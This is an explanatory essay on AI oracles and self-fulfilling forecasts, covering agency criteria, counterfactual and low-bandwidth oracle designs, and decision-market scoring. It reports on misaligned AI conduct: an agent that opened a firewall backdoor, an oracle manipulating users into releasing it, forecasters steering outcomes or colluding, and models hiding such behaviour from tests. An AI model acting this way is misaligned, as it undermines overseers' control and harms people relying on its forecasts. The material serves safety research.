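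This approach suits systems whose workings nobody understands. *Goals Without Authors*, by the AI safety organization LawZero, recounts a report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's firewall. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. Asking what goal such a model seems to be pursuing may help an investigator guess where to look next, even if nothing inside the model resembles a human desire.

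In 2018, Laurent Orseau and two colleagues made a similar idea precise by measuring how much a goal shortens the description of what a system does. For example, "it tries to win" replaces a very long list of a chess engine's moves. Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this method. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so naming a goal can't shorten it. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

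LawZero's own definition combines several properties, each a matter of degree. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call something agentic to the extent that it scores highly on three "pillars":

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.
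- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently.

They argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger. A clever system with goals can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for any particular end.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has no goal, but that one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. For an event that happens 30 percent of the time, the first classifier would learn to report 0.3 and the second about 0.46. The second is biased in what it reports, but that doesn't mean it would prefer the event to happen.

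The ordinary score is not neutral once reports affect outcomes because, like every strictly proper rule, it rewards some accurate forecasts more than others. Fornasiere and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that an estimator that accounts for its own influence may have an incentive to select outputs that make themselves true.

### Predictions that work like intentions

Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective, which philosophers have applied to beliefs, also applies to forecasters. When the list and the basket differ, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast of 0.9 and 75 percent of the banks suffer a run. If it changes the forecast to 0.75, it behaves like the detective.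 If it publishes more alarming stories until 90 percent of the banks have suffered a run, it behaves like the shopper. The original forecast is the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of newspaper printed it.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) distinguishes predictions from decisions by the reasons for them. A tennis player may predict that she will lose because her opponent is better, or decide to lose because she wants to save her strength. She expects to lose in both cases, but the first reason bears on whether she will lose and the second on whether to lose.

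Both questions arise for Heitzig's oracle, which a founder consults about her startup, because the evidence leaves it with three correct answers. If the oracle reports 0.9 because it favours the company's success, it has in effect decided what to bring about. If it picks one of the three answers at random, it still affects the company, but not for any reason to do with the company.

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that prediction and decision are much closer than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true, that a person holds out of a wish for it to come true, and whose content includes both of these facts about it. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) illustrates the view with Tamsin, who is inclined both to go to bed and to stay up reading. Velleman holds that people have a standing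 desire to know what they are doing. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will stay up, this desire gives her an additional motive to do so, which may be enough to make her stay up. If she had believed that she would go to bed, the same desire would have swayed her towards bed instead.

Before she forms either belief, Tamsin can therefore accept whichever she likes without being wrong. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Holton's *Free Will XV* quotes a passage in which Velleman distinguishes it from the idea that the laws of nature leave the future open. Even if they don't, there may be more than one correct way to describe what will happen, because the description helps to cause it. In another of Velleman's examples, a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient there. The doctor may have conclusive evidence that the patient will go to one ward, but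 he would still be right if he named another, within reason. A forecaster is in the same position whenever its readers would make any of several forecasts come true.

But knowing that a forecast will fulfil itself doesn't make it an intention. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) describes an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake. Nobody would say that he intends to stay awake. Velleman's definition of intention excludes this case because the man's belief didn't come from a desire to stay awake.

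The same condition would distinguish between two oracles that both tell the founder 0.9 and both know that the answer will come true. Suppose the first started with an arbitrary answer of 0.95 and adjusted it for people's reactions until it settled at 0.9. The second compared the futures that each answer would bring and picked the one in which the company succeeds. Only the second has anything like an intention to make the company succeed. Both oracles know the same things about their influence, so on Velleman's account an examiner would have to find out how each one arrived at its answer.

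A predictor trained for accuracy might seem to have a general desire to fulfil its own expectations, since training favours forecasts that come true. Michael Bratman objected to Velleman that if such a desire moves us to act, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel moved to trip. This seems wrong about people, but it describes a real danger in a forecaster that developers select on live results, which might fulfil gloomy expectations as readily as hopeful ones because either can earn a good score.

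Fernandes argues that Velleman's account leaves the choice unexplained. Tamsin's belief that she will stay up may be justified once she has it, since it is then part of the evidence. Before that, the evidence doesn't favor it over the alternative, so the account depends on her being able to believe what she likes. A program can pick a number without any such power. The evidence doesn't determine which number it picks, but that doesn't explain the pick either, and its developers would still need to find out which rule or learned preference was responsible.

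Fernandes finds it more promising to say that people seem free to choose only while they don't know what they will choose. Hieronymi denies that being certain about a decision prevents someone from making it. A woman may believe a friend who confidently predicts that the woman will adopt a child, and still have to reach that decision herself. If Hieronymi is right, an oracle that could predict its own answer perfectly might still have a choice about it.

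### Five systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems. For the three pillars, it gives the features that matter most.

| System | Has influence | Adapts to its influence | Selected for its effects | Useful to treat as having goals | Three pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes, if someone reads it | No | No | No | Very low on all three |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Not by itself | Only if developers compared the policies it trained | Slightly | Can only give scores; little goal-directedness |
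| Monitor with a veto | Yes | Usually not by itself | Only if developers tuned it on results | Often | Can block actions; goals unclear |
| Forecaster selected on realised scores | Yes | The selection process does | Yes | Yes, over many rounds | May have little intelligence |
| Oracle choosing among fixed points | Yes | Yes, if it works out how people will respond | Not necessarily | Yes, if its choices favour certain outcomes | Intelligent; goals depend on how it chooses |

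A thermometer influences people without being an agent. A family that sees a reading of 5 degrees may light a fire, but the thermometer would show 5 degrees even if people usually responded to low readings by opening a window. Influence alone is therefore little evidence of agency, though it still matters for safety, since a faulty thermometer can lead a nurse to miss a fever.

The disagreement over the frozen reward model is about its history. Suppose there were two copies with identical parameters. Developers used the first without trying any others, but kept the second because it had trained the best policy out of ten candidates. Only the second was selected for its effects, although both give every answer the same score. Neither copy would adapt if a policy learned to exploit its preference for long answers. The scores would stay the same until developers noticed and replaced the model.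 Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent is therefore the wider process that includes the developers.

The case for the intentional stance is strongest for the monitor with a veto, because "it is trying to protect the shared server" may correctly predict which commands it will block, including commands it has never seen. But if an engineer wired the software backwards, so that a high suspicion score let a command through, a frozen monitor that reads only the command would keep giving dangerous commands high scores and so let them through. By the adaptation test, this means it was never trying to protect anything. A monitor built from a language model might adapt by reversing its scores if its instructions described the wiring. Giving either monitor a veto expands its affordances without changing anything inside it.

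Selection and the three pillars lead to different conclusions about whether the forecaster is agentic. If a company tries a hundred crude formulas in a hundred towns, the winning formula may cause many bank runs even though it can't learn or reason. It would score very low on intelligence, so it would hardly count as agentic under the pillars. But the company's search took the place of intelligence the formula might otherwise have needed, so the low score is little reason to think depositors are safe.

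Whether the oracle passes most of the tests depends on how it chooses among correct predictions. If it always reports the lowest correct probability, it will adapt to changes in how people respond, but it won't be aiming at anything in particular. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, such as by picking the least committal prediction about the future. This could remove the oracle's preference, but the chosen prediction would still help determine what happened.

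### Is an oracle either ignored or an agent?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a powerful AI that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that if people act on the system's advice "in any way, then it's an agent". If that is right, the system can avoid being an agent only if nobody acts on its advice, and there would be little point in building it.

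Another participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent's statements must therefore depend on what its listeners will do, whereas an oracle's answer depends on something like truth, which doesn't change with how people plan to use the answer.

Suppose a traveller asks which of two bridges is safe, and only the north bridge is. A truthful oracle will name the north bridge whether the traveller plans to cross it or to repair the south one. An adviser who wants the traveller to drown will name the south bridge if the traveller trusts the advice, and the north bridge if the traveller always does the opposite. The oracle doesn't gain the adviser's motive when the traveller acts on its answer, so the objection is too strong.

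The reply sets aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the correct answer depends on how people will respond. The test in those cases is whether the forecaster changes its report to keep the outcome the same. Take the bank whose risk of a run is 0.3 + 0.5q, and suppose its readers begin to react the opposite way, so that the risk becomes 0.8 − 0.5q. A forecaster that wants a run will switch from printing 1 to printing 0, which keeps the risk at 80 percent. An honest forecaster will switch from 0.6 to about 0.53, and the risk will change with it. But when several answers are correct, an honest forecaster can still pick the one it prefers. The reply therefore defends only oracles that choose among correct answers without regard to their effects.

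The type of question also matters. One critic of the paper points out that a developer could train a model only to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". Similarly, a user might ask an oracle what code to install in a robot and install whatever it says. Truthful answers to such questions can have a strong effect on the world in the direction of a goal, because the user asks for the most effective action and then takes it.

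Even so, the user can change the goal. If someone asks the chess model for the worst move and plays it every time, the model will help them lose. A system trying to win would have a reason to mislabel the moves. So an honest oracle can supply most of an agent's skill without resisting when people use that skill for another goal.

The defender of the paper also describes a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system that takes many actions per second over several years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. The defender thinks that such a system, if competent, would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Today's language models are further along the spectrum, with rewards for outcomes over shorter periods and less contact with the outside world. At the other end are systems whose training depends directly on their outputs and not on what those outputs cause. The defender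 thinks that a competent system of this kind is much less likely to be a powerful agent.

The critic accepts the spectrum but expects agency to arise more easily. For example, a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it has learned to its own situation. A third participant argues that if less agentic training also produces less ability for the same amount of computing, developers who need a certain level of ability will have to use more computing, which could bring some of the agency back. Nobody in the discussion offers measurements, and the third participant thinks it may take experiments to find the net effect.

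### Agency in the whole system

Someone in the same discussion suggested that a model might not be an agent but that "the model + the way it is used" might be. A common design in reinforcement learning works this way. One component, the critic, is trained only to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring. Another, the actor, takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

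Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats the actor in an actor-critic system as mere machinery will conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world. In their more detailed model, the critic and the actor are separate agents. The critic aims to predict accurately, and the actor aims to follow the critic's advice. In a less detailed model, they form one agent that tries to obtain reward. A government could combine with an honest forecaster in a similar way by asking it for the risk of a bank run under each of twenty policies and adopting the one with the lowest risk. The government would supply the aim, and the forecaster would supply most of the knowledge of how to achieve it.

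Influence can also enter through a component that seems only to describe users. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and training would produce different recommendations. Together, the recommender and its training process would then adapt to how the recommender influences people, which the design was meant to prevent.

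What a diagram includes also affects who seems to be making the decisions. In Kenton and colleagues' method, if a diagram leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the method labels those effects as decisions. A diagram of the newspaper that omits the editor could therefore make the forecast look like the decision-maker. Including everyone can cause a different mistake. When a person and a robot share a goal, the method treats all their decisions as one agent's, which Kenton and colleagues consider incorrect.

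The law can hold someone responsible without settling which of these descriptions is right. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes rely on fictions about it to assign blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's mental state. The paper proposes treating AI systems as agents without legal personhood, whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies. The law already does this when it holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work. The proposed framework separates a system's legal status from questions of attribution and governance.

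For the company with a hundred formulas, this approach would focus on the people who decided to keep whichever formula scored best on live results. The formula has no intentions, and these people may never have wanted a bank run, but they could have tested the formulas on old records instead. The honest newspaper is a harder case. Its editor refits the forecast to the evidence and its readers try to protect their savings, yet the risk of a run settles at 60 percent, when a forecast of 0 would have kept it at 30. Attribution requires some account of what the editor should have done, and printing a false 0 is not obviously the right answer.

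The people who receive a forecast also keep some responsibility for their response. Hieronymi distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that no decision can affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of a fatal illness and no way to change it, so she can only plan around the risk. Someone else may be certain to accept a job, but only because she is certain to decide to accept it. Suppose a finance minister reads that a bank run is 90 percent likely and could prevent it by guaranteeing deposits. The minister would be wrong to treat the run like the genetic risk, because the forecast may be accurate only if it correctly predicts that the minister will do nothing.

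## Oracles whose answers are hidden or restricted

A predictor gains nothing by influencing its readers if its score never depends on what they do. Developers could arrange this by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. They could also let people read every answer but allow the predictor so few possible answers that none could do much harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed both designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, calling the first a counterfactual oracle and the second a low-bandwidth oracle.

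They assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes its reward, and at least one answer it could give would lead its users to release it. Once released, it would collect the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle of this kind would give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to answer usefully.

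### Scoring only what nobody reads

Someone asks the counterfactual oracle about a quantity F, and it produces an answer o. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally there is an "erasure event", in which nobody sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, and scores it with a proper scoring rule S. The reward is

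R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a disease outbreak is 90 percent likely if nobody warns the health service and 20 percent likely if officials read a warning. The oracle's answer is erased unread one time in a hundred, and the oracle is scored only in those cases, using the Brier penalty. If it answers 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.09 in an erased case and 0.0009 overall. If it answers 0.2, these figures are 0.58 and 0.0058. Cases where officials read the answer add nothing to either total. The best answer is therefore the probability of an outbreak when the answer is erased, which the oracle can't change because nobody reads the answer in those cases. An answer that would trick people into releasing the oracle wouldn't improve the oracle's score, as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring.

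*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold a real answer.

The forecast of 90 percent is wrong once officials read it, but it is a useful baseline because it shows them what will probably happen if they do nothing. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. The question also has a definite answer when the forecast is hidden, which it may not have when the forecast is public. If officials act on any forecast of at least 50 percent, every forecast of the outbreak will be wrong once they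 have read it. An oracle scored on what happens after officials read its forecast would do best by announcing 50 percent, which is 30 points too high.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the mechanism on 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors saw a forecast, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network was trained only on cases where the forecast was erased and nobody saw it, and its error on those cases fell to zero. Its forecasts were still wrong when investors read them. For example, a company that would have earned 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training didn't reward the network for making it. The network still ranked the companies correctly, since each one earned 1.3 times its forecast. But it was far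 too simple to plan for its readers' reactions, so the experiment shows what this training rewards, not how a more capable system would behave.

### A short list of safe answers

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a fixed list, perhaps just "yes" and "no". If the list is longer, its designers could estimate how long the shortest dangerous message would be and allow only shorter ones. People always read the answer, and the reward can depend on what happens next. For instance, the oracle might have to predict which of n companies' shares will rise most in the next week. Its reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 26 companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.96 and the worst 0.

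The design also suits questions that have no obvious correct answer. A funder could ask the oracle which of several research projects to support, pay for that project and another chosen at random, and base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" could be entirely subjective.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can say but doesn't remove its incentive to steer events. In the outbreak example, suppose the oracle can answer only "likely" or "unlikely" and is rewarded for being right. If it says "likely", officials act and it is right 20 percent of the time. If it says "unlikely", nobody acts and it is right 10 percent of the time, so it says "likely". But if a better health service could cut the risk to 5 percent, "likely" would be right only 5 percent of the time. The oracle would then say "unlikely", nobody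 would act, and the chance of an outbreak would be 90 percent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The outbreak question passes this test if a warning cuts the risk to 20 percent but fails if it cuts it to 5 percent. To apply the test, the user must already know roughly how well the response will work.

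Combining several short answers can also defeat the restriction. If five bits is the longest message that is certainly safe, one oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two such oracles could together choose among 1,024, but each might supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the user has to check and reward one oracle's answer before consulting the other. Each oracle's reward must also depend on a single answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several.

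### An answer about another world

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong situation, because it assumes that no answer will arrive, and the reader knew when asking that one would. In his startup example, a counterfactual oracle would report a 0.4 chance of success, which is the company's chance if no answer is given, but the chance would fall to 0.31 once investors had read the report.

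Critics of LawZero's early proposal for a non-agentic AI made a similar complaint. They argued that much of the point of a prediction is that people will use it, so a system that predicts as if its words had no effect will be less accurate about the world its users live in. If it also has to predict as if it didn't exist, it must assume a world where its chips, electricity and engineers are doing something else, and where the economy and even the weather could be slightly different as a result.

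The objection is right about what the number means, but how much this matters depends on the decision being made. An official deciding whether to act needs the 90 percent figure, while a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare after the warning needs the 20 percent figure and will prepare far too many if it uses the other. Choosing between vaccination and school closures requires a forecast for each.

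*Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles, concedes that a counterfactual answer might have no real meaning for its reader. Some of the best questions avoid this problem by asking for the results of human work. A team could ask what report it would write over the next year if the oracle's answer were erased. If the answer is erased, the team writes the report and the automated system compares it with the oracle's answer. Otherwise, the team immediately gets a predicted report, whose arguments may be sound even though the team never does the year of work that would have produced them.

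Heitzig would have an oracle report a set of probabilities that accounts for people reading the report. In simple cases, the set is a range between the probability if the oracle stays silent and the correct forecast reached by repeatedly revising that probability to account for readers' reactions. Suppose the risk of a bank run is 0.4 if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.3 + 0.5q if it prints q. The oracle would report "0.4 to 0.6". This simple form requires that a higher forecast never make the outcome less likely, so it doesn't cover the outbreak. It also assumes that readers don't react more strongly to a range than they would to any single number in it.

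### What erasure costs and what it guarantees

The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one in a hundred is erased, it must answer about 200,000 questions to get 2,000 training examples. Erasure also does harm. If the oracle produces 1,000 outbreak warnings like the one above, about ten will never reach officials, and about seven outbreaks will happen that a warning would have prevented. Erasing fewer answers reduces this harm but slows learning. Someone must still find out what happened in each erased case. If the question was whether a treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment without seeing the forecast.

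Training on old, settled questions would take far fewer resources, but it would leave out the situations in which people are waiting for the answer. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the advantage of random selection. If the choice of training examples comes after the system has answered, and the system can't predict the choice, the examples it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's design in machine learning terms. The essential features it lists include random selection, supervised training that never stops, and correct answers that the oracle can't influence.

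Random erasure improves on training with historical data. A model that had learned to maximize its score by influencing readers would show no sign of this on old bank failures, which its forecasts cannot affect. Under random erasure, it would predict a run with certainty at a bank whose risk without a forecast was 0.4, and training would correct it about one time in a hundred.

The guarantee concerns typical behaviour, however, and one answer might be enough to cause a disaster. If a model gave ten manipulative answers, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none was erased. Christiano's argument also requires the system to have learned to behave well on its training examples.

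### Other oracles and later questions

Hiding one answer isn't enough if people can get the same information elsewhere. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson, Adam Jermyn and Johannes Treutlein (2023) point out that users whose answer is erased will probably rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the second answer, the oracle will still influence the outcome used to score the first.

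They describe the same problem between companies. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices, each oracle would predict what would happen if nobody read its own answer, but people would probably still read the other's. With the bank from the previous example, each would predict about 0.3 + 0.5q, where q is the other's forecast. The two forecasts match only if both are almost exactly 0.6, the fixed point that erasure was supposed to keep out of their training. Each oracle would learn to answer 0.4 if both answers were erased together, but the competing companies would have to coordinate to use the same random draw.

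An oracle could be asked about a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build another one. Ruling out all oracles solves this but makes the answers less relevant. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein note that a world without AI might still produce useful safety research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear how to train an oracle to predict such a world, since no random draw can produce an example of it. They suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities, which would keep that world closer to the real one.

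Two oracles might also cooperate deliberately. An oracle earns a reward only when its own answer is erased, and when that happens people are usually reading the other oracle's answer. Each could therefore slant its answer to make the other's question easier, losing a little accuracy but gaining more when the other does the same. An oracle would have no reason to do this if it took the other's behaviour as fixed, but it might do so if it expected similar systems to reason as it did, even without exchanging messages. Users could prevent this cooperation by never letting the periods covered by two oracles' forecasts overlap, but that too would require worldwide coordination.

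A single oracle could have a similar motive if it valued its score on later questions. It might discourage people from asking more questions to keep its total error low, or encourage many easy ones to maximize its number of correct answers. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein think it plausible that many training methods will by default produce an oracle concerned only with the current question, but they are uncertain and say that nobody can yet guarantee or test for this. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the concern is weaker for ordinary gradient descent than for methods that copy the best performers.

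### Influence that a model could work out for itself

A capable model could infer that its forecasts will affect their own outcomes, even if no forecast in its training data ever did. Training only on answers that nobody reads removes the reward for self-fulfilling answers, but it doesn't determine what a model will do if it has learned elsewhere that forecasts can affect outcomes.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine this problem in language models that predict text about the world. Such models are trained on many people's reasoning about the effects of predictions, and could apply it to their own. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model would steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People might refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted that it would end badly,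 but a prediction that looked good to them could still fulfil itself. Sometimes even an unwelcome prediction can. If a trusted model predicts a fall in share prices, each shareholder does better by selling, although all of them would prefer that nobody sold.

As one remedy, Hubinger and colleagues consider having the model predict a world in which people ignore its output. But people would rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI having taken control. A better approach is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model to assume that result. This makes Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure an assumption in the question. The model might still infer that someone may have tampered with the generator, and other AI systems might still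 anticipate its answer and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds containing no powerful AI at all.

They also consider asking only about the past, for instance the months between the end of the training data and the model's completion. A prediction can't change what has already happened, although the model's knowledge that it exists tells it something about how those months went. The ideal would be a model that never takes its own influence into account, but they don't know how to train one reliably. (A later proposal has the model treat its own report as an intervention.)

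To look for the problem in existing models, Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that uses its influence to make prediction easier should favour simple experiments. But researchers often run simple experiments, so a model might predict one even if it isn't using its influence. To check for this, the tester repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. The test works only on models that haven't trained on such questions, and a model that was deliberately hiding its behaviour could pass it.

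## Forecasts conditional on the response

In the outbreak example, a forecaster could tell officials that the risk is 90 percent if they do nothing and 20 percent if they act. If the forecast affects the outbreak only through what officials decide, both numbers stay correct after the officials read them.

Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. For the school that gives extra help to any student with a forecast below 0.5, no single announced probability could be right, but the pair "0.7 with help, 0.4 without" is right whether or not the school helps.

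Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if

P(outcome | action, do(forecast)) = P(outcome | action).

Here "do(forecast)" means setting the forecast to a particular value. The equation holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. Suppose an analyst knows only which things can affect which others, not how strongly. Boeken and colleagues prove that the analyst can then be sure a correct forecast exists only if every path from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action.

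Conditional forecasts also make retraining simpler. The newspaper needed many seasons to approach its fixed point, but a school that records graduation rates separately for students who did and didn't get help needs to refit only once. This requires enough data and that there continue to be students in both groups.

### The forecast that nobody checks

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. The funder asks a forecaster about both, pays for the one with the higher forecast, and then applies the Brier penalty to that forecast. The other forecast gets no score because that project never happens.

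| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A forecaster who wants a low penalty will therefore lie about A. An audit wouldn't catch the lie, because over many such pairs of projects, a tenth of the funded ones would succeed, as forecast, and nobody would have any results to compare with the false forecasts for A.

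Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. If the predictor gives a single number, its best-scoring forecast is 70 percent, so the unit withholds extra care. Suppose the unit instead asks for the risk with and without extra care, and picks the option with the lower predicted risk. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected penalty of 0.16. If the predictor falsely reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent, the patient doesn't get it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

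Markets have a related problem. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels all bets on the actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. One trader agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70 percent. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, so this trader can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. If the trader raises A's forecast to 70 percent and pushes B's below that, the manager hires the worse developer and the trader collects the reward. The trader gains most from the choice where the market's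 forecast is most wrong, even if the outcome of another choice is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this conflict is general. When a lone forecaster advises someone who always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the best action is chosen and that the forecast for it is honest. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its user doesn't have to specify how good or bad each one would be.

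The two projects show why the familiar scoring rules fail. Under any symmetric, strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, an honest forecast gets its lowest average score when the true chance is 0.5. The forecaster would therefore prefer to be scored on B than on A under any of these rules. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes it as generally hard to make real decisions with something like a prediction market.

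Some ways of choosing between projects even reward the forecaster for lying about the one that goes ahead. Boeken and colleagues construct such a case, which also works with the numbers used here. Suppose the funder prefers A and switches to B only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for A and at least 0.4 for B. The forecaster's best report is 0.4 for both. The funder then picks B, which succeeds a tenth of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.18, still less than the 0.25 for an honest forecast.

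### Choosing at random

If the funder sometimes pays for the project with the lower forecast, a lie about A can be detected. Suppose she funds the project with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other project 10 percent of the time. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.234, but reporting 0.05 for A lowers it to 0.126, because she would fund A and test that forecast only one time in ten.

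Chen and colleagues fix this by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. A penalty on the unlikely project is then multiplied by ten, which exactly offsets its one-in-ten chance of being applied. The expected penalty becomes the sum of the penalties for the two projects, whichever one the funder is more likely to choose. It is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for the honest forecast and 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425 for the lie.

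Getting honest forecasts this way makes the funder's decisions worse. The chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.46 because she knowingly funds B, the worse option, a tenth of the time. If she funds B only one time in a hundred, she must multiply the scores in those cases by a hundred, and a market that pays its traders could owe very large sums. For example, if the largest payment for any action is $1,000 before multiplying and the budget is $10,000, every action needs at least a 10 percent chance of being chosen. The best of five actions can then have at most a 60 percent chance, and the scheme is impossible with eleven actions because the minimum chances add up to more than 100 percent.

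Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honesty about every action the uniquely best policy only if every action has some chance of being taken. They acknowledge that people may not believe a promise to choose at random, since a manager who has just learned which developer is faster will want to hire that one. In the intensive care unit, keeping the promise would mean withholding care from patients who would probably die without it. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that a machine learning system would need a huge number of decisions to get enough examples of a very rare action. Counterfactual oracles have a similar drawback, because some of their useful answers must go unread.

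### Paying for success, or for accuracy alone

The impossibility result doesn't cover rules that reward good outcomes. If the funder pays the forecaster one unit for a success and nothing for a failure, the forecaster will want her to choose A. But forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B would earn as much as honest ones, since only the ranking matters. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider asking an expert only for a recommendation, not for probabilities. They show that payments can make it best for the expert to recommend the right action, without the decision maker having to choose at random. This holds for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximizes expected value.

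Boeken and colleagues keep the probabilities by adding a small reward for accuracy to the reward for success. Suppose the forecaster gets one unit for a success plus 0.3 × (1 − Brier penalty). The following reports then have these expected rewards:

| Report | Project funded | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B | A | 0.725 |
| 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | A | 0.677 |
| 0.05 for A, 0.1 for B | B | 0.373 |

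The accuracy reward has to be smaller than the difference in value between the projects, here 0.4, or it could lead the forecaster to favour the more predictable one. The funder must know roughly the size of that difference before she asks. If the projects' chances were 0.50 and 0.49, the accuracy reward would have to be below 0.01, which leaves very little incentive to get the numbers right.

This design deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. That is fine if the funder can specify what she wants, but Hudson points out that this is often hard and is a well-known difficulty in AI alignment. The design can also fail if an outcome changes what the funder wants or her ability to report it honestly. A forecaster paid according to her later satisfaction might earn more by recommending whatever makes her easy to satisfy.

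Boeken and colleagues' other solution scores only the gap between a forecast and the probability it brought about, using the repeated outcomes described earlier. For n results of the same action, a fraction p̂ of them successes, the estimated squared gap for a forecast q is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation in the outcomes. If the forecast is 0.5 and six of ten similar projects succeed, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are correct on average.

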